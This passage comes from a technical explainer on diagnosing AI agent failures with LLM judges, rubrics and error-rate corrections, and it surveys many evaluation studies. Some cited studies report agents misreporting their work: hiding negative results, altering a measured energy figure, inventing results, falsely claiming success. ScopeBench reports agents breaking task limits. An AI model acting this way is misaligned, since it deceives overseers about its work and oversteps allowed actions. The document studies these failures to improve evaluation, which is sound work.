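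Some of the issues Agentic CLEAR identifies couldn't have caused a failure. The ten most common issues for a coding agent include missing comments and documentation. But hidden tests decide whether those tasks succeed, and a missing comment doesn't make a test fail. Agentic CLEAR is therefore better suited to reviewing the quality of an agent's work than to explaining why runs failed.

### Applying a finished list

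The first step is to clean and shorten the traces. Jiang and colleagues kept the first 6,000 and last 12,000 characters of each, because final errors and timeouts tend to come near the end. Those 18,000 characters would be 0.6% of an average trace in *Graphectory Viewer*. This kind of cut is also more likely to keep symptoms than causes, because an early decisive error can easily be in the middle section that is removed.

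It is often safer to keep everything the agent wrote and shorten the tool results, which usually make up most of the trace. But this may remove the line the agent misread. Docent can instead show a judge a window of messages around a known error. The messages keep their original numbers, so citations still point to the right place in the full trace.

Next comes the rubric, the written instructions for the judge. A name and a one-line definition are rarely enough, so each mode needs decision rules and examples. Here is what an entry might look like:

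| Part | Entry for "misread tool result" |
|---|---|
| Assign when | A tool result states something and the agent later says or does the opposite |
| Do not assign when | The tool result was itself wrong, or the agent corrected the mistake in time |
| Borderline with another mode | If the agent never looked at the result, use "relied on something unchecked" |
| Example | Lisbon, step 3: takes fare A to include a checked bag |
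| Near miss | Lisbon, step 1: searches for the wrong date, but no tool result contradicted it |

The judge then answers in a fixed format that code can read:

```json
{
  "mode": "misread_tool_result",
  "step": 3,
  "tool_quote": "A: direct, €180, cabin bag only",
  "agent_quote": "includes a bag",
  "confidence": "high"
}
```

A program can reject any answer whose quotations don't appear in the trace. This catches invented evidence, though a real quotation may still fail to support the label. The format can also restrict the judge to a fixed set of failure modes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how to do this by passing the category names from a discovery step to the next step as the only permitted answers.

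The labels a judge can choose from should depend on the run. After discovery, Jiang and colleagues had a judge label 528 sets of three runs: one with no help, one with notes from earlier runs and one with a skill. The judge labelled 10.4% of the runs without help "skill-guided success", although the researchers gave them no skill. Perhaps some agents found other skills in their environment, or the judge, which read all three runs in one prompt, may have carried the label over from the run with a skill. A one-line rule would have flagged these cases for a person to check.

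Before the full run, people label a gold set, and the developer compares the judge's answers with theirs. One part of the set serves for revising the rubric and the rest for the final test, because a rubric tuned on certain traces will look better on those traces than on new ones. The test also makes it possible to correct the judge's counts. Let p be the true fraction of runs with a failure mode, s the fraction of those runs that the judge catches, and f the fraction of other runs that it flags by mistake. The fraction it flags in total is

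q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a mode occurs in 5% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 8.75% of all runs, and more than half of those flags will be wrong. The formula recovers the true 5%, but only if the gold set estimates f well. An estimate of 3% for f would give 7.5% instead. For a rare mode, the gold set therefore needs plenty of traces without the failure as well as enough with it. The correction also applies only to the total and doesn't show which flags are wrong.

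The model version and the prompt should stay fixed during the full run. Traces that fit no failure mode should get the label "other" and go back to discovery if they accumulate. Some results are useful before any statistical analysis. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that finding tool access problems may lead researchers to adjust the test environment.

### Letting code handle what it can

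Some problems leave an exact sign in the log, and code can find those without a language model.

| Problem | What the code looks for | What still needs reading |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The harness stopped the run at its time limit | Was the agent stuck or just slow? |
| Malformed tool call | The arguments don't match the tool's required format | Did the agent correct the call? |
| Context overflow | The model provider rejected an input as too long | Why had the input grown so long? |
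| Blocked page | "403 Forbidden" or a CAPTCHA | Was there another source? |

It's usually best to give the judge these findings as facts and let it choose the label. A rule that treated every timeout as the cause of failure would attribute the Lisbon failure to the payment service, although the second payment went through. But when a crash ends the run, as in the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found, code can set the run aside before any judge sees it.

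*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses code and an LLM judge, GPT-5, to find failures in agents that research questions on the web. The code extracts each tool call with the reasoning behind it and searches the log for signs of blocked pages. GPT-5 then compares what the agent meant to do with the call it made. It also reads the traces for strategic failures, such as stopping too early or relying on search snippets without opening the page.

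For one agent, MiroThinker-30B, they report technical errors in 7,242 of 19,574 steps. Code alone could identify five of their error categories: unreadable calls, nonexistent tools, badly formatted arguments, dead links and blocked pages. These make up only 27% of the errors. In another 64%, the agent used the wrong tool for its purpose or searched in the wrong kind of place, and recognizing this generally takes some understanding of what the agent was trying to do. Better rules could catch some of these errors, such as the common mistake of pasting a web address into a search engine, which code can spot easily.

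Neither kind of technical error helps much to explain why a run failed. On GAIA, a set of research questions, 72% of the steps had one, but the agent got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, a harder web-search test, only 25% of the steps had one, but the agent got just 17% right.

Failures of strategy track the results much more closely. In most of the comparisons, the share of runs in which the judge found no such failure was within a few points of the share of correct answers. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their taxonomy. The match could also arise because a judge that has evidence that an answer is wrong looks for a mistake to explain it, and can usually find one, since most successful runs contain errors too.

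### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Needs | Tends to miss | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive clustering | Traces and a reviewer | Failures that the summaries leave out | One per trace, plus a few for each round of grouping |
| Batch mining | A varied sample | Rare failures | About 245 for a sample of 240 |
| Agentic CLEAR | Logs split into separate model calls | Harness faults and unstated requirements | Steps + 3 per trace, plus grouping |
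| Code alone | Logs in a consistent format | Errors of meaning | None |
| Judge with a rubric | A finished list and a gold set | Anything not on the list | One per trace |
| Code plus judge | All of the above for both | Anything not on the list | One per trace, fewer if code removes crashed runs |

Judging every step takes more computation than the number of calls suggests. Most agents send their whole history to the model at each step, so a judge that reads the input to every step rereads the early part of the run many times. For 50 steps of equal length, the judge reads about 25 times as much text as it would by reading the trace once.

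A complete pipeline can combine the cheaper methods. In the sketch below, code removes crashed runs first so the discovery step doesn't use up categories on them. The sample sizes and thresholds are only starting points.

```text
# 1. Code collects facts
for run in runs:
    run.facts = parse(run.log)     # timeouts, bad calls, overflow, crashes
    run.text  = shorten(run.log)   # keep agent messages and step numbers
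valid  = runs without a harness crash
failed = valid runs that failed the check

# 2. A model discovers modes
sample = varied_sample(failed, 300)
notes  = for each run in sample:
             model("Which unrecovered error came first? Quote it.", run)
groups = merge(model("Group by cause", batch)
               for batch in shuffled_batches(notes, 60))
while some group is too broad and has at least 20 runs:
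    replace it with model("Split by cause", traces in the group)
repeat with new batches; keep the groups that recur
rubric = people check samples, then write rules and examples

# 3. People test the judge
gold = people label 200 randomly chosen failed runs
tune, test = split(gold)
revise rubric until judge(tune) agrees well enough with people
s, f = hit rate and false-alarm rate for each mode on test

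# 4. The judge labels everything
for run in failed:
    answer = judge(rubric + ["other"], run.text, run.facts)
    if a quotation is not in run.log: retry once, then send to a person
if more than 10% of labels are "other": return to step 2

# 5. Code corrects the counts
for mode in rubric:
    q    = flagged runs / failed runs
    p    = (q - f[mode]) / (s[mode] - f[mode])
    rate = p * failed runs / valid runs
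```

Much of the work is in step 3. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace. At that rate, one person would spend 67 to 80 hours on the 200 gold traces, and a second annotator would double the total hours.

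## How far judges and people agree on the type of failure

In studies that compare judges' labels with people's, the two agree fairly well on failures that leave a clear sign in the trace. They agree much less when the label depends on something the agent failed to do or on why it made a choice. Even a judge that agrees well with people can make a type of failure that is disappearing seem to persist.

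### Worked examples in MAST

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, the judge used for MAST's counts, with and without worked examples from traces that people had labelled. The judge did much better with the examples.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Recall (share of people's labels that it found) | 62% | 77% |
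| Precision (share of its own labels that were right) | 68% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy makes both versions of the judge look better than they are because most failure modes are labeled absent. Based on the figures, people marked a mode as present in about one of every six decisions, so a judge that never marked anything would have been about 84% accurate. Recall is more informative. Even with examples, the judge missed nearly a quarter of the failures people had marked.

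The test was also small. The human-labelled collection contains only 21 traces, which works out at about 50 marks across 14 modes, or three or four per mode. That is enough to show that examples help, but not how well the judge recognises any particular mode.

### Harbor's twelve categories

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* used a much larger gold set and got lower scores. Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of failed traces and wrote one sentence about what went wrong in each, and the researchers turned clusters of these sentences into candidate categories. Two people then labelled 200 traces independently, with a pooled kappa of 0.66. (The paper's appendix describes it differently, with 182 traces, 18 candidate categories and two panels of three annotators.)

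The researchers dropped six candidate categories because people agreed too little on them. One panel used "calculation mismatch" for almost any wrong number and never used three of the other categories.

Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the remaining twelve categories. Its input for each failed run was the task, the code and output of the pass/fail check, a reference solution and the full trace. It had to cite evidence for each category it assigned. Its pooled kappa against the gold labels was 0.51 after 14 rounds of rewording the definitions.

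That score is probably too high, because the researchers reworded the definitions using the same traces they used for the final test. It is also hard to compare with the 0.66 between people. The gold set counts a category as present if anyone on either panel marked it, so each panel would score higher against the gold set than against the other panel. The two raters in the earlier worked example had a kappa of 0.56 with each other, but each would score 0.81 against their combined labels. It would be fairer to compare the judge with a third panel that had no part in the gold set.

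The judge then labelled 6,028 failed runs from 45 benchmarks. The runs came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in two harnesses. The table shows the average across the six model and harness pairings, with the range in brackets.

| Category | Meaning | Failed runs with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | The task wanted a short answer and the agent's was wrong | 26% (23–27%) |
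| Algorithmic bug | The program runs but has a specific defect | 19% (15–23%) |
| Hidden-test regression | The work passes the tests supplied with the task but fails the hidden ones | 8% (5–10%) |
| Silent deliverable | The agent acts as if it has finished, but the required file doesn't exist | 5% (1–7%) |
| Environment block | Missing data, software or network access stops the work | 5% (3–9%) |
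| Syntax or language error | The program doesn't parse or compile | 1% (1%) |
| Six less reliable categories combined | | 19% (17–24%) |

On the six categories that the table lists separately, the judge's kappa averaged 0.61, compared with 0.71 between people. The paper calls this human-rater quality, which is generous, since the researchers chose these six because the judge had done well on them.

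Wrong answers, bugs and hidden-test regressions are the most common named categories for all three models. The researchers take this as a sign of a persistent capability gap, meaning that the models lack the knowledge, comprehension or reasoning to solve the tasks. But "wrong factual answer" explains little. It applies to a short-answer task whenever the answer is wrong and no more specific category fits, however complicated the reasoning behind it. An agent could get this label because it misread a search result or because it never knew the subject. The label nearly restates the result of the check, which may be why it is easy to agree on.

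On average, at least 18% of the failed runs got no label. The rates for each pairing add up to between 79% and 86%, even though a run could have three labels. Some of the unlabeled runs may have failed because the task was faulty. The researchers dropped six categories, including the one for checks that enforce an unstated requirement.

### Why judges miss unverified claims

The judge was especially poor at spotting what *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* calls an "unverified claim", where the agent declares a task done without running a proper check, even though one was available. The judge used this label about a tenth as often as it should have.

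Missing checks are hard to label partly because the judge has to cite evidence, and no single line of a trace shows that an agent never ran a test. The judge has to read the whole trace and be confident that it didn't overlook one. It also has to decide what counts as a proper check. Under these definitions, running the program counts, but confirming that the file exists doesn't.

The definition makes the label rarer still, because it is a last resort. Suppose an agent writes a program with an off-by-one error and submits it without running it. A person who considers each category separately might mark both the bug and the missing check. The judge is told to prefer the bug, so the missing check isn't counted, even though a developer might find it more useful to know about. Relying on something unchecked is a recurring failure in hand-built taxonomies, so its near absence from the judge's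 labels is weak evidence that agents have stopped doing it.

Small differences also separate the neighbouring categories:

| What the agent did before declaring success | Label |
|---|---|
| Ran the tests that came with the task, and they passed | Hidden-test regression |
| Ran a check that it had written itself, and it passed | False success claim |
| Ran no check, or only confirmed that the code parsed | Unverified claim |

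When the researchers tightened the definition of a false success claim and edited an unrelated category at the same time, the judge moved cases into "unverified claim". The change in counts would have suggested that agents were checking their work less, although the traces were the same. The researchers found it safer to edit one definition at a time.

Timeouts should be much easier to label, since the harness often records them. With a short definition, the judge reached a kappa of 0.48. With a longer one that told it to rank timeouts above other categories, it never chose the label and kappa fell to 0. Using a separate call to the judge for each category took twelve times as many calls as a single prompt in which the judge filled three places from the full list of categories, and gave worse results.

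The judge also missed cases where the agent's output had the right values under the wrong names, such as `user_id` where the check expected `userId`. The gold set had only two cases of "wrong target", where the agent changes a part of the program that can't affect the result, so any score for that type would be close to meaningless.

### Visible failures and inferred causes

Judges can agree that something went wrong but disagree about why. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies systems that store facts for an agent and must keep them up to date. Its judges agreed fairly well on whether a failure counted as "drift", but showed little or no agreement beyond chance on the mechanism by which the wrong fact prevailed (kappa between 0.00 and 0.09 on every benchmark).

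People had the same problem, but less severely. When two annotators described what they saw without knowing the taxonomy, they agreed on 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. When they had to choose a category from the taxonomy, they agreed on 50%, with a kappa of 0.42. The gap is wide, although the percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the annotators labelled only about a dozen cases.

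The two annotators agreed with the judge about drift in only 58% and 42% of cases, and both found less of it than the judge did. According to the paper, agreement between judges cannot establish that the categories are real. Two judges may share a tendency to report drift where people don't.

An average can hide differences in agreement between failure modes. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labelled 330 cases in which several agents discussed a medical question. Their average kappa was 0.76, but it ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across nine failure modes. They agreed most on whether the group had overruled a correct minority view (0.88), which a reader can check by comparing the messages with the right answer. They agreed least on whether deference to authority had distorted an agent's reasoning (0.65), which requires judging why the agent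 changed its mind.

### What a judge can see beyond the trace

Some failures are hard to find from a transcript alone. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave agents 100 research problems, mostly taken from recent scientific papers. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments and write a report. Eight pairings of model and harness produced 800 traces.

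In one run, the agent reported that a trimmed-down neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the figure in its report based on an assumption that its code never tested. A judge has to compare the report with the file to notice this.

Three experts developed a list of 45 failure patterns and labelled 50 of the traces. Fei and colleagues then compared the experts' labels with those of two judges, both of which used Claude Opus 5. One judge read only the transcript, in a single call. The other worked as an agent, with access to the code, logs and data that the original agent had produced.

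| | Transcript only | With the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa for the 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Kappa for four broad causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Fei and colleagues plausibly credit the gain in recall to the files, but the second judge had other advantages. It could run code and work for up to 90 turns, it followed a detailed rubric, and an automatic checker rejected analyses that lacked specific evidence. Isolating the effect of the files would require giving both judges the same instructions and number of turns.

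The study's most common pattern is "uncorrected self-awareness", which the judge found in 82.5% of runs. The agent writes down a serious flaw in its own work, then reports its conclusion unchanged. Other common patterns are overclaiming while hiding negative results (78.1%), drawing conclusions that the method doesn't support (77.5%) and describing methods that the code doesn't implement (72.1%). Engineering problems such as crashes and broken commands make up only 7.9% of all labels.

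One of the case studies shows how hard it is to tell 45 failure patterns apart. An agent reported that a simple model's errors in forecasting a building's heating and cooling load were 22.4% lower than a neural network's. But the network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. The abstract still opened with the 22.4%. Fei and colleagues classify this run as "unremediated adversarial evidence", meaning that the agent didn't address evidence against its conclusion. "Uncorrected self-awareness" would fit just as well. Yet the first pattern counts towards a lack of scientific integrity and the second towards a lack of cognitive depth, so choosing between two similar labels changes even the totals for the broad categories.

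The judge's instructions may also have raised the rates. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in most runs, and it assigned almost 16 of the 45 patterns to the average run. If the published accuracy, precision and recall pool all the yes/no decisions, they imply only about 10 patterns per run on the 50 validation traces. Either those traces had unusually few problems, or the judge was less strict when it labelled them.

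This makes one of the study's findings harder to interpret. Agents made claims that their own files didn't support at almost the same rate in all eight pairings, while the strongest models invented results much less often. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are unlikely to get rid of unsupported claims. They may be right, but the rates could also be similar because the judge was told to find dozens of problems and so found the same common ones everywhere. Agreement scores for individual patterns would help to settle this, but the paper gives none. It also treats the cognitive-depth patterns as less certain, and these include the most common pattern of all.

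### Errors that judges and people share

A judge can match its gold labels perfectly and still be wrong if the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues found content-filter crashes that human annotators had blamed on agents, and a judge that blamed the same agents would have scored well. Such shared errors are more likely when the judge and the annotators work from the same evidence, as in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, where both read the same rendering of each trace.

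High agreement between people can also come from the labelling procedure. Fei and colleagues report that their experts had a kappa of 0.85, but only after five rounds of labelling traces and revising the taxonomy until they reached consensus.

MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after spending about ten hours resolving disagreements. In a later round, people applied the finished definitions to two agent frameworks not used to build the taxonomy, and kappa was 0.79. The second score is the better guide to how clear the definitions are. It measures agreement among people, according to the paper's methods section, although the introduction mentions it next to the judge's score as if it were a further test of the judge. Cemri and colleagues don't give a separate score for the judge on the new frameworks.

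A judge may also be lenient towards models related to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own runs as well as those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it marked algorithmic bugs in 16.5% of its own runs, 19.5% of GPT-5.4's and 20.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's. In the AutoResearch study, where Claude Opus 5 was the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 received the fewest failure labels of all eight pairings. Neither result proves favouritism, since these models may really have made fewer such mistakes. Researchers could check by measuring the judge's agreement with people separately for each model's traces.

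### How judge errors distort a trend

Judge errors also change the apparent size of a trend. The previous section's formula for correcting a judge's counts used its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Statisticians usually call the hit rate sensitivity (Se), and they replace the false-alarm rate with specificity (Sp), the fraction of runs without the failure that the judge correctly leaves unmarked. In these terms, the same correction is

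p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose a failure mode falls from 5% of runs with an older model to 2% with a newer one.

| | Older model | Newer model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 2% | −60% |
| Correct flags | 4% | 1.6% | −60% |
| False alarms | 4.75% | 4.9% | +3% |
| Observed rate | 8.75% | 6.5% | −26% |

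The failure has become 60% rarer, but the judge's counts show a fall of only 26%. Even if the failure disappeared, the judge would still report it in 5% of runs. A researcher who trusted the raw counts might wrongly conclude that the failure will persist in stronger models. The correction recovers the true rate for the newer model: (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.02.

Real judges also report failures that aren't there, some more often than others. The published figures for MAST's judge imply an average specificity of about 97%. If its specificity were the same for every mode, a mode that never occurred would still be reported in about 3% of traces.

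The fall in percentage points is easier to estimate than the relative fall. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the Sp − 1 in the numerator, which leaves

true change = observed change / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is 2.25 / 0.75, or 3 percentage points. If the researchers wrongly believed that the specificity was 0.96, they would estimate a fall from 6.25% to 3.3%, which is still about three points but a relative fall of 47% instead of 60%.

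All this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' traces. Suppose instead that the true rate stays at 5%, but the newer model describes its work so convincingly that the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.50. The observed rate would fall from 8.75% to 7.25%, and the model would seem to have improved. The false-alarm rate can change too. If most false alarms come from runs that failed in some other way, they will become rarer as that failure does. Researchers who compare model generations therefore need a separate gold set for each generation.

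### The correction in use

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to agents that test the security of web applications. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent is told to retrieve a secret code, and most runs also limit what it may do. In one task, for example, the agent must not change who owns a support ticket. The agent can't get the code without breaking these limits, so submitting it proves a violation.

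Agents can also break the limits without submitting the code, so a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the remaining traces. Across 1,440 runs with limits, submitted codes proved 227 violations and the judge found 331 more.

The researchers tested the judge on 100 traces that five people had labelled. It flagged all 74 traces that the majority considered violations, but also 9 of the 26 that the majority considered clean, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 65.4%. People were divided on eight of the nine false alarms, with one or two of the five seeing a violation. On the 68 traces where all five people agreed, the judge's label matched theirs 67 times.

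These traces had been available while the researchers were developing the judge, so they ran a second test on new traces. An expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts labelled 50 traces it had flagged and 50 it hadn't. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged traces and found none in the others.

In the sample, the judge cleared 50 of 64 clean traces, a specificity of 78%. But flagged traces made up half the sample and only 27.3% of the full set, so the researchers weighted the two halves to match the full set. Of the 50 flagged traces in the sample, 14 were false alarms. False alarms therefore make up 27.3% × 14/50, or 7.6%, of the full set, and correctly cleared traces make up 72.7%. The weighted specificity is 72.7 / (72.7 + 7.6), or 90.5%.

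Caldwell and colleagues apply the correction only to the traces the judge reviewed, then add the proven violations. The table shows the result for three of the eight models.

| Agent's model | Proven violations | Flagged by the judge among the rest | Total before correction | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 49.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
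| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.4% |

For Trinity, the correction reduces the estimated number of violations to zero. The judge's specificity is 90.5%, so it would flag 9.5% of traces even if none contained a violation, and it flagged only 9.3% of Trinity's. The 16 flagged runs may still include real violations.

The corrected totals depend heavily on the choice of specificity. If Caldwell and colleagues had used the 65.4% from the first test, the correction would have removed all the judge's findings for six of the eight models. The 100% sensitivity is also uncertain, because finding no violations in 50 unflagged traces is compatible with a violation rate of nearly 6% among such traces, which would put the sensitivity at about 82%. They include the uncertainty of the second test in their error margins and treat the uncorrected totals as their main result.

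They also use the same sensitivity and specificity for all eight models, and warn that the judge's errors may depend on the model, the task or the length of the trace. If the judge raises more false alarms on Sonnet's traces than on Opus's, part of the measured gap between the two models comes from the judge, and this correction would not remove that part.

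## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Step attribution means identifying the step in a trace where a failed run went wrong. Developers then know which prompt, tool or decision to look at first. The choice of step also affects the counts of failure types, because a judge that picks a different step often assigns a different label.

Researchers usually report two scores. Exact-step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge names the step that people marked. For systems with several agents, responsible-agent accuracy is the share in which the judge names the right agent. The agent is much easier to guess than the step, because a run might involve only four agents but 50 steps.

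### Three ways to question a judge

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set out the task in its current form and introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs, to test it. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled anew for each question, and they have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

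Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. But in the formal definition, correcting a mistake also includes adjusting all the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the wrong date at step 1 of the Lisbon trace decisive, even though the agent fixed it by itself, because a run with no mistakes from step 1 onwards would succeed. This may be why Barke and colleagues found a Who&When run whose agents had recovered from the step marked as decisive.

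Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o:

- **Whole trace.** The judge reads everything and names an agent and a step in one answer.
- **Step by step.** The judge sees one more step each time, says whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

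The table averages the results over the two kinds of run, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 53.5% and 14.2% as the scores of "the best method", but they belong to two different methods.

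A judge that reads the whole trace can compare what all the agents did, which helps it identify the one at fault. But language models often miss details in long texts, which makes it harder to pick out the exact step. Even so, on the Magentic-One runs, the judge came within five steps of the marked step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method.

The step-by-step judge can focus on one action at a time, but it has to decide before seeing the consequences, and a single false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, it has a 73% chance of reaching a mistake at step 4 but only a 14% chance of reaching one at step 20. False alarms also shift blame to agents that act early. Binary search shows the judge less text in each round, but a wrong first choice discards the half that contains the mistake.

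Combining the methods raised exact-step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3%. The researchers used the whole trace to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. The combined method used almost nine times as many tokens as a single whole-trace prompt.

These 2025 results come from an old model, but one is still relevant to counting failures. All three methods attributed failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as did the human annotators. Totals can be roughly right even when many individual attributions are wrong, provided the errors cancel out, which they won't if they all point to the same agent.

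### Checking rules before asking the judge

Barke and colleagues' AgentRx system gives the judge a list of rules the agent broke to help it find the critical error, which is the first one the agent didn't recover from. AgentRx then assigns that error to one of nine categories. The counts below come from the percentages published for the human labels, which account for 169 of the 170 runs.

| Category | Meaning | Runs |
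|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Ignores a directive or departs from the plan | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | Lacks information needed for the task | 21 |
| Invention of new information | States something that no source supports | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one | 13 |
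| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | 10 |
| System failure | A tool or service is unreachable | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user wants | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | Calls a tool with missing or malformed arguments | 1 |

AgentRx converts traces into a common format. A language model then writes constraints, which are rules that a sound run should satisfy. It bases some on the tool schemas, which specify what each tool accepts and returns, and on the policy document if there is one. These constraints apply to the whole run. The model writes others at each step, based on the task and what has happened so far.

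Each constraint has a guard, the condition under which it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the Lisbon trace, the guard might be "the agent reserves a flight" and the assertion "the fare includes a checked bag". The constraint would not apply at steps 1 and 2 and would fail at step 3. Code checks the constraints it can, such as whether an agent that reports 11 available T-shirts has counted them correctly, and a language model checks the rest.

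Every violation goes into a log with its step number and evidence. The judge reads the log alongside the task, the trace and a checklist of yes/no questions about the nine categories. It may dismiss a violation, since an agent can break a rule without making the run fail.

On customer-service runs from τ-bench, AgentRx found the critical step 42.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a method adapted from Who&When. A fairer comparison is with a plain judge that gets the categories but no log or checklist, which scored 29.9%. On the other three groups of runs, AgentRx beat the plain judge by only 2 to 10 percentage points. These gains are somewhat overstated because each comes from the best of several variants. On the cloud-incident runs, the best variant used the checklist without any constraints. Adding constraints also raised the cost of a diagnosis from $0.05 to $0.18 per trace in the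 cheaper version, which writes them all at once.

### Every error or only the first

A judge can also look for all the errors in a trace. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Its joint score requires both the right location and the right category. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18.3% on research questions and 5.0% on coding tasks. Its location score on the research questions was 54.6%, so locating errors was only part of the difficulty. The coding traces were too long for three of the models to process.

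Those scores are now out of date, and they measure something different from finding the decisive step. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, and many of these have little impact. The researchers added output length limits to the coding agent's instructions to provoke more errors.

Traverse has newer judges and more traces. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected its 1,423 runs, some with mistakes and some without, for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that is wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any solution. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77 on whether there was one and 0.73 on where it was.

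The table shows how often six judges found the marked step in runs that contained a mistake.

| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal tasks, exact | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
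| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science runs are much shorter, with about ten steps on average instead of roughly 30, and only 38 of them contain a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on software mainly because it seldom reported a mistake. It flagged only 31.7% of the software runs that had one, so it named no step in the rest. It named the right step in 23% of those it flagged, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low exact-step score can therefore mean that a judge flags too few runs, which a change of prompt might fix, or that it names the wrong step in the runs it flags.

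Traverse's labels need further checks before they can be treated as causes of failure. In the larger collection behind the benchmark, software agents solved 72% of the tasks on which they had made a mistake. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single turning point because the failure had built up gradually, so a judge that must name one step in every failed run will name one in these runs too.

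### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues used the same kind of labels to train Scout, a model with only four billion parameters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels for each training trace and had it write out reasons for them. They first trained Scout to imitate this reasoning, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded it when its verdicts matched the human labels.

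The reward had to deal with an obvious shortcut. Most steps are correct, so a model can agree with most labels by approving everything. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout approves and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. For a run with a mistake, the reward is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

A model that approves every step has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. The average of the two would be 0.5 even though the model finds no mistakes, but their product is 0. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any mistakes.

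Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in scientific tasks it wasn't trained on. Agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also rose from 81.8% to 90.2% when Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task. But Scout chose by estimating whether each attempt was correct as a whole, so the gain shows that it can recognise a bad run, which is easier than finding the step where it went wrong.

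### How much of the run the judge should see

Who&When records what the agents wrote but leaves out much of what they read, such as their instructions and the exact history each one received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that these gaps prevent a developer from reliably finding the fault in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs.

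Judges found the marked step much more often when they had the inputs and the description of the system. A judge that read the whole trace found it in 28% of runs with this information and 16% without it. A judge that worked as an agent and looked up parts of the trace as needed found it in 30% with the information and 17% without it. Letting the agent also re-run the system from suspect steps raised its score from 30% to 33%.

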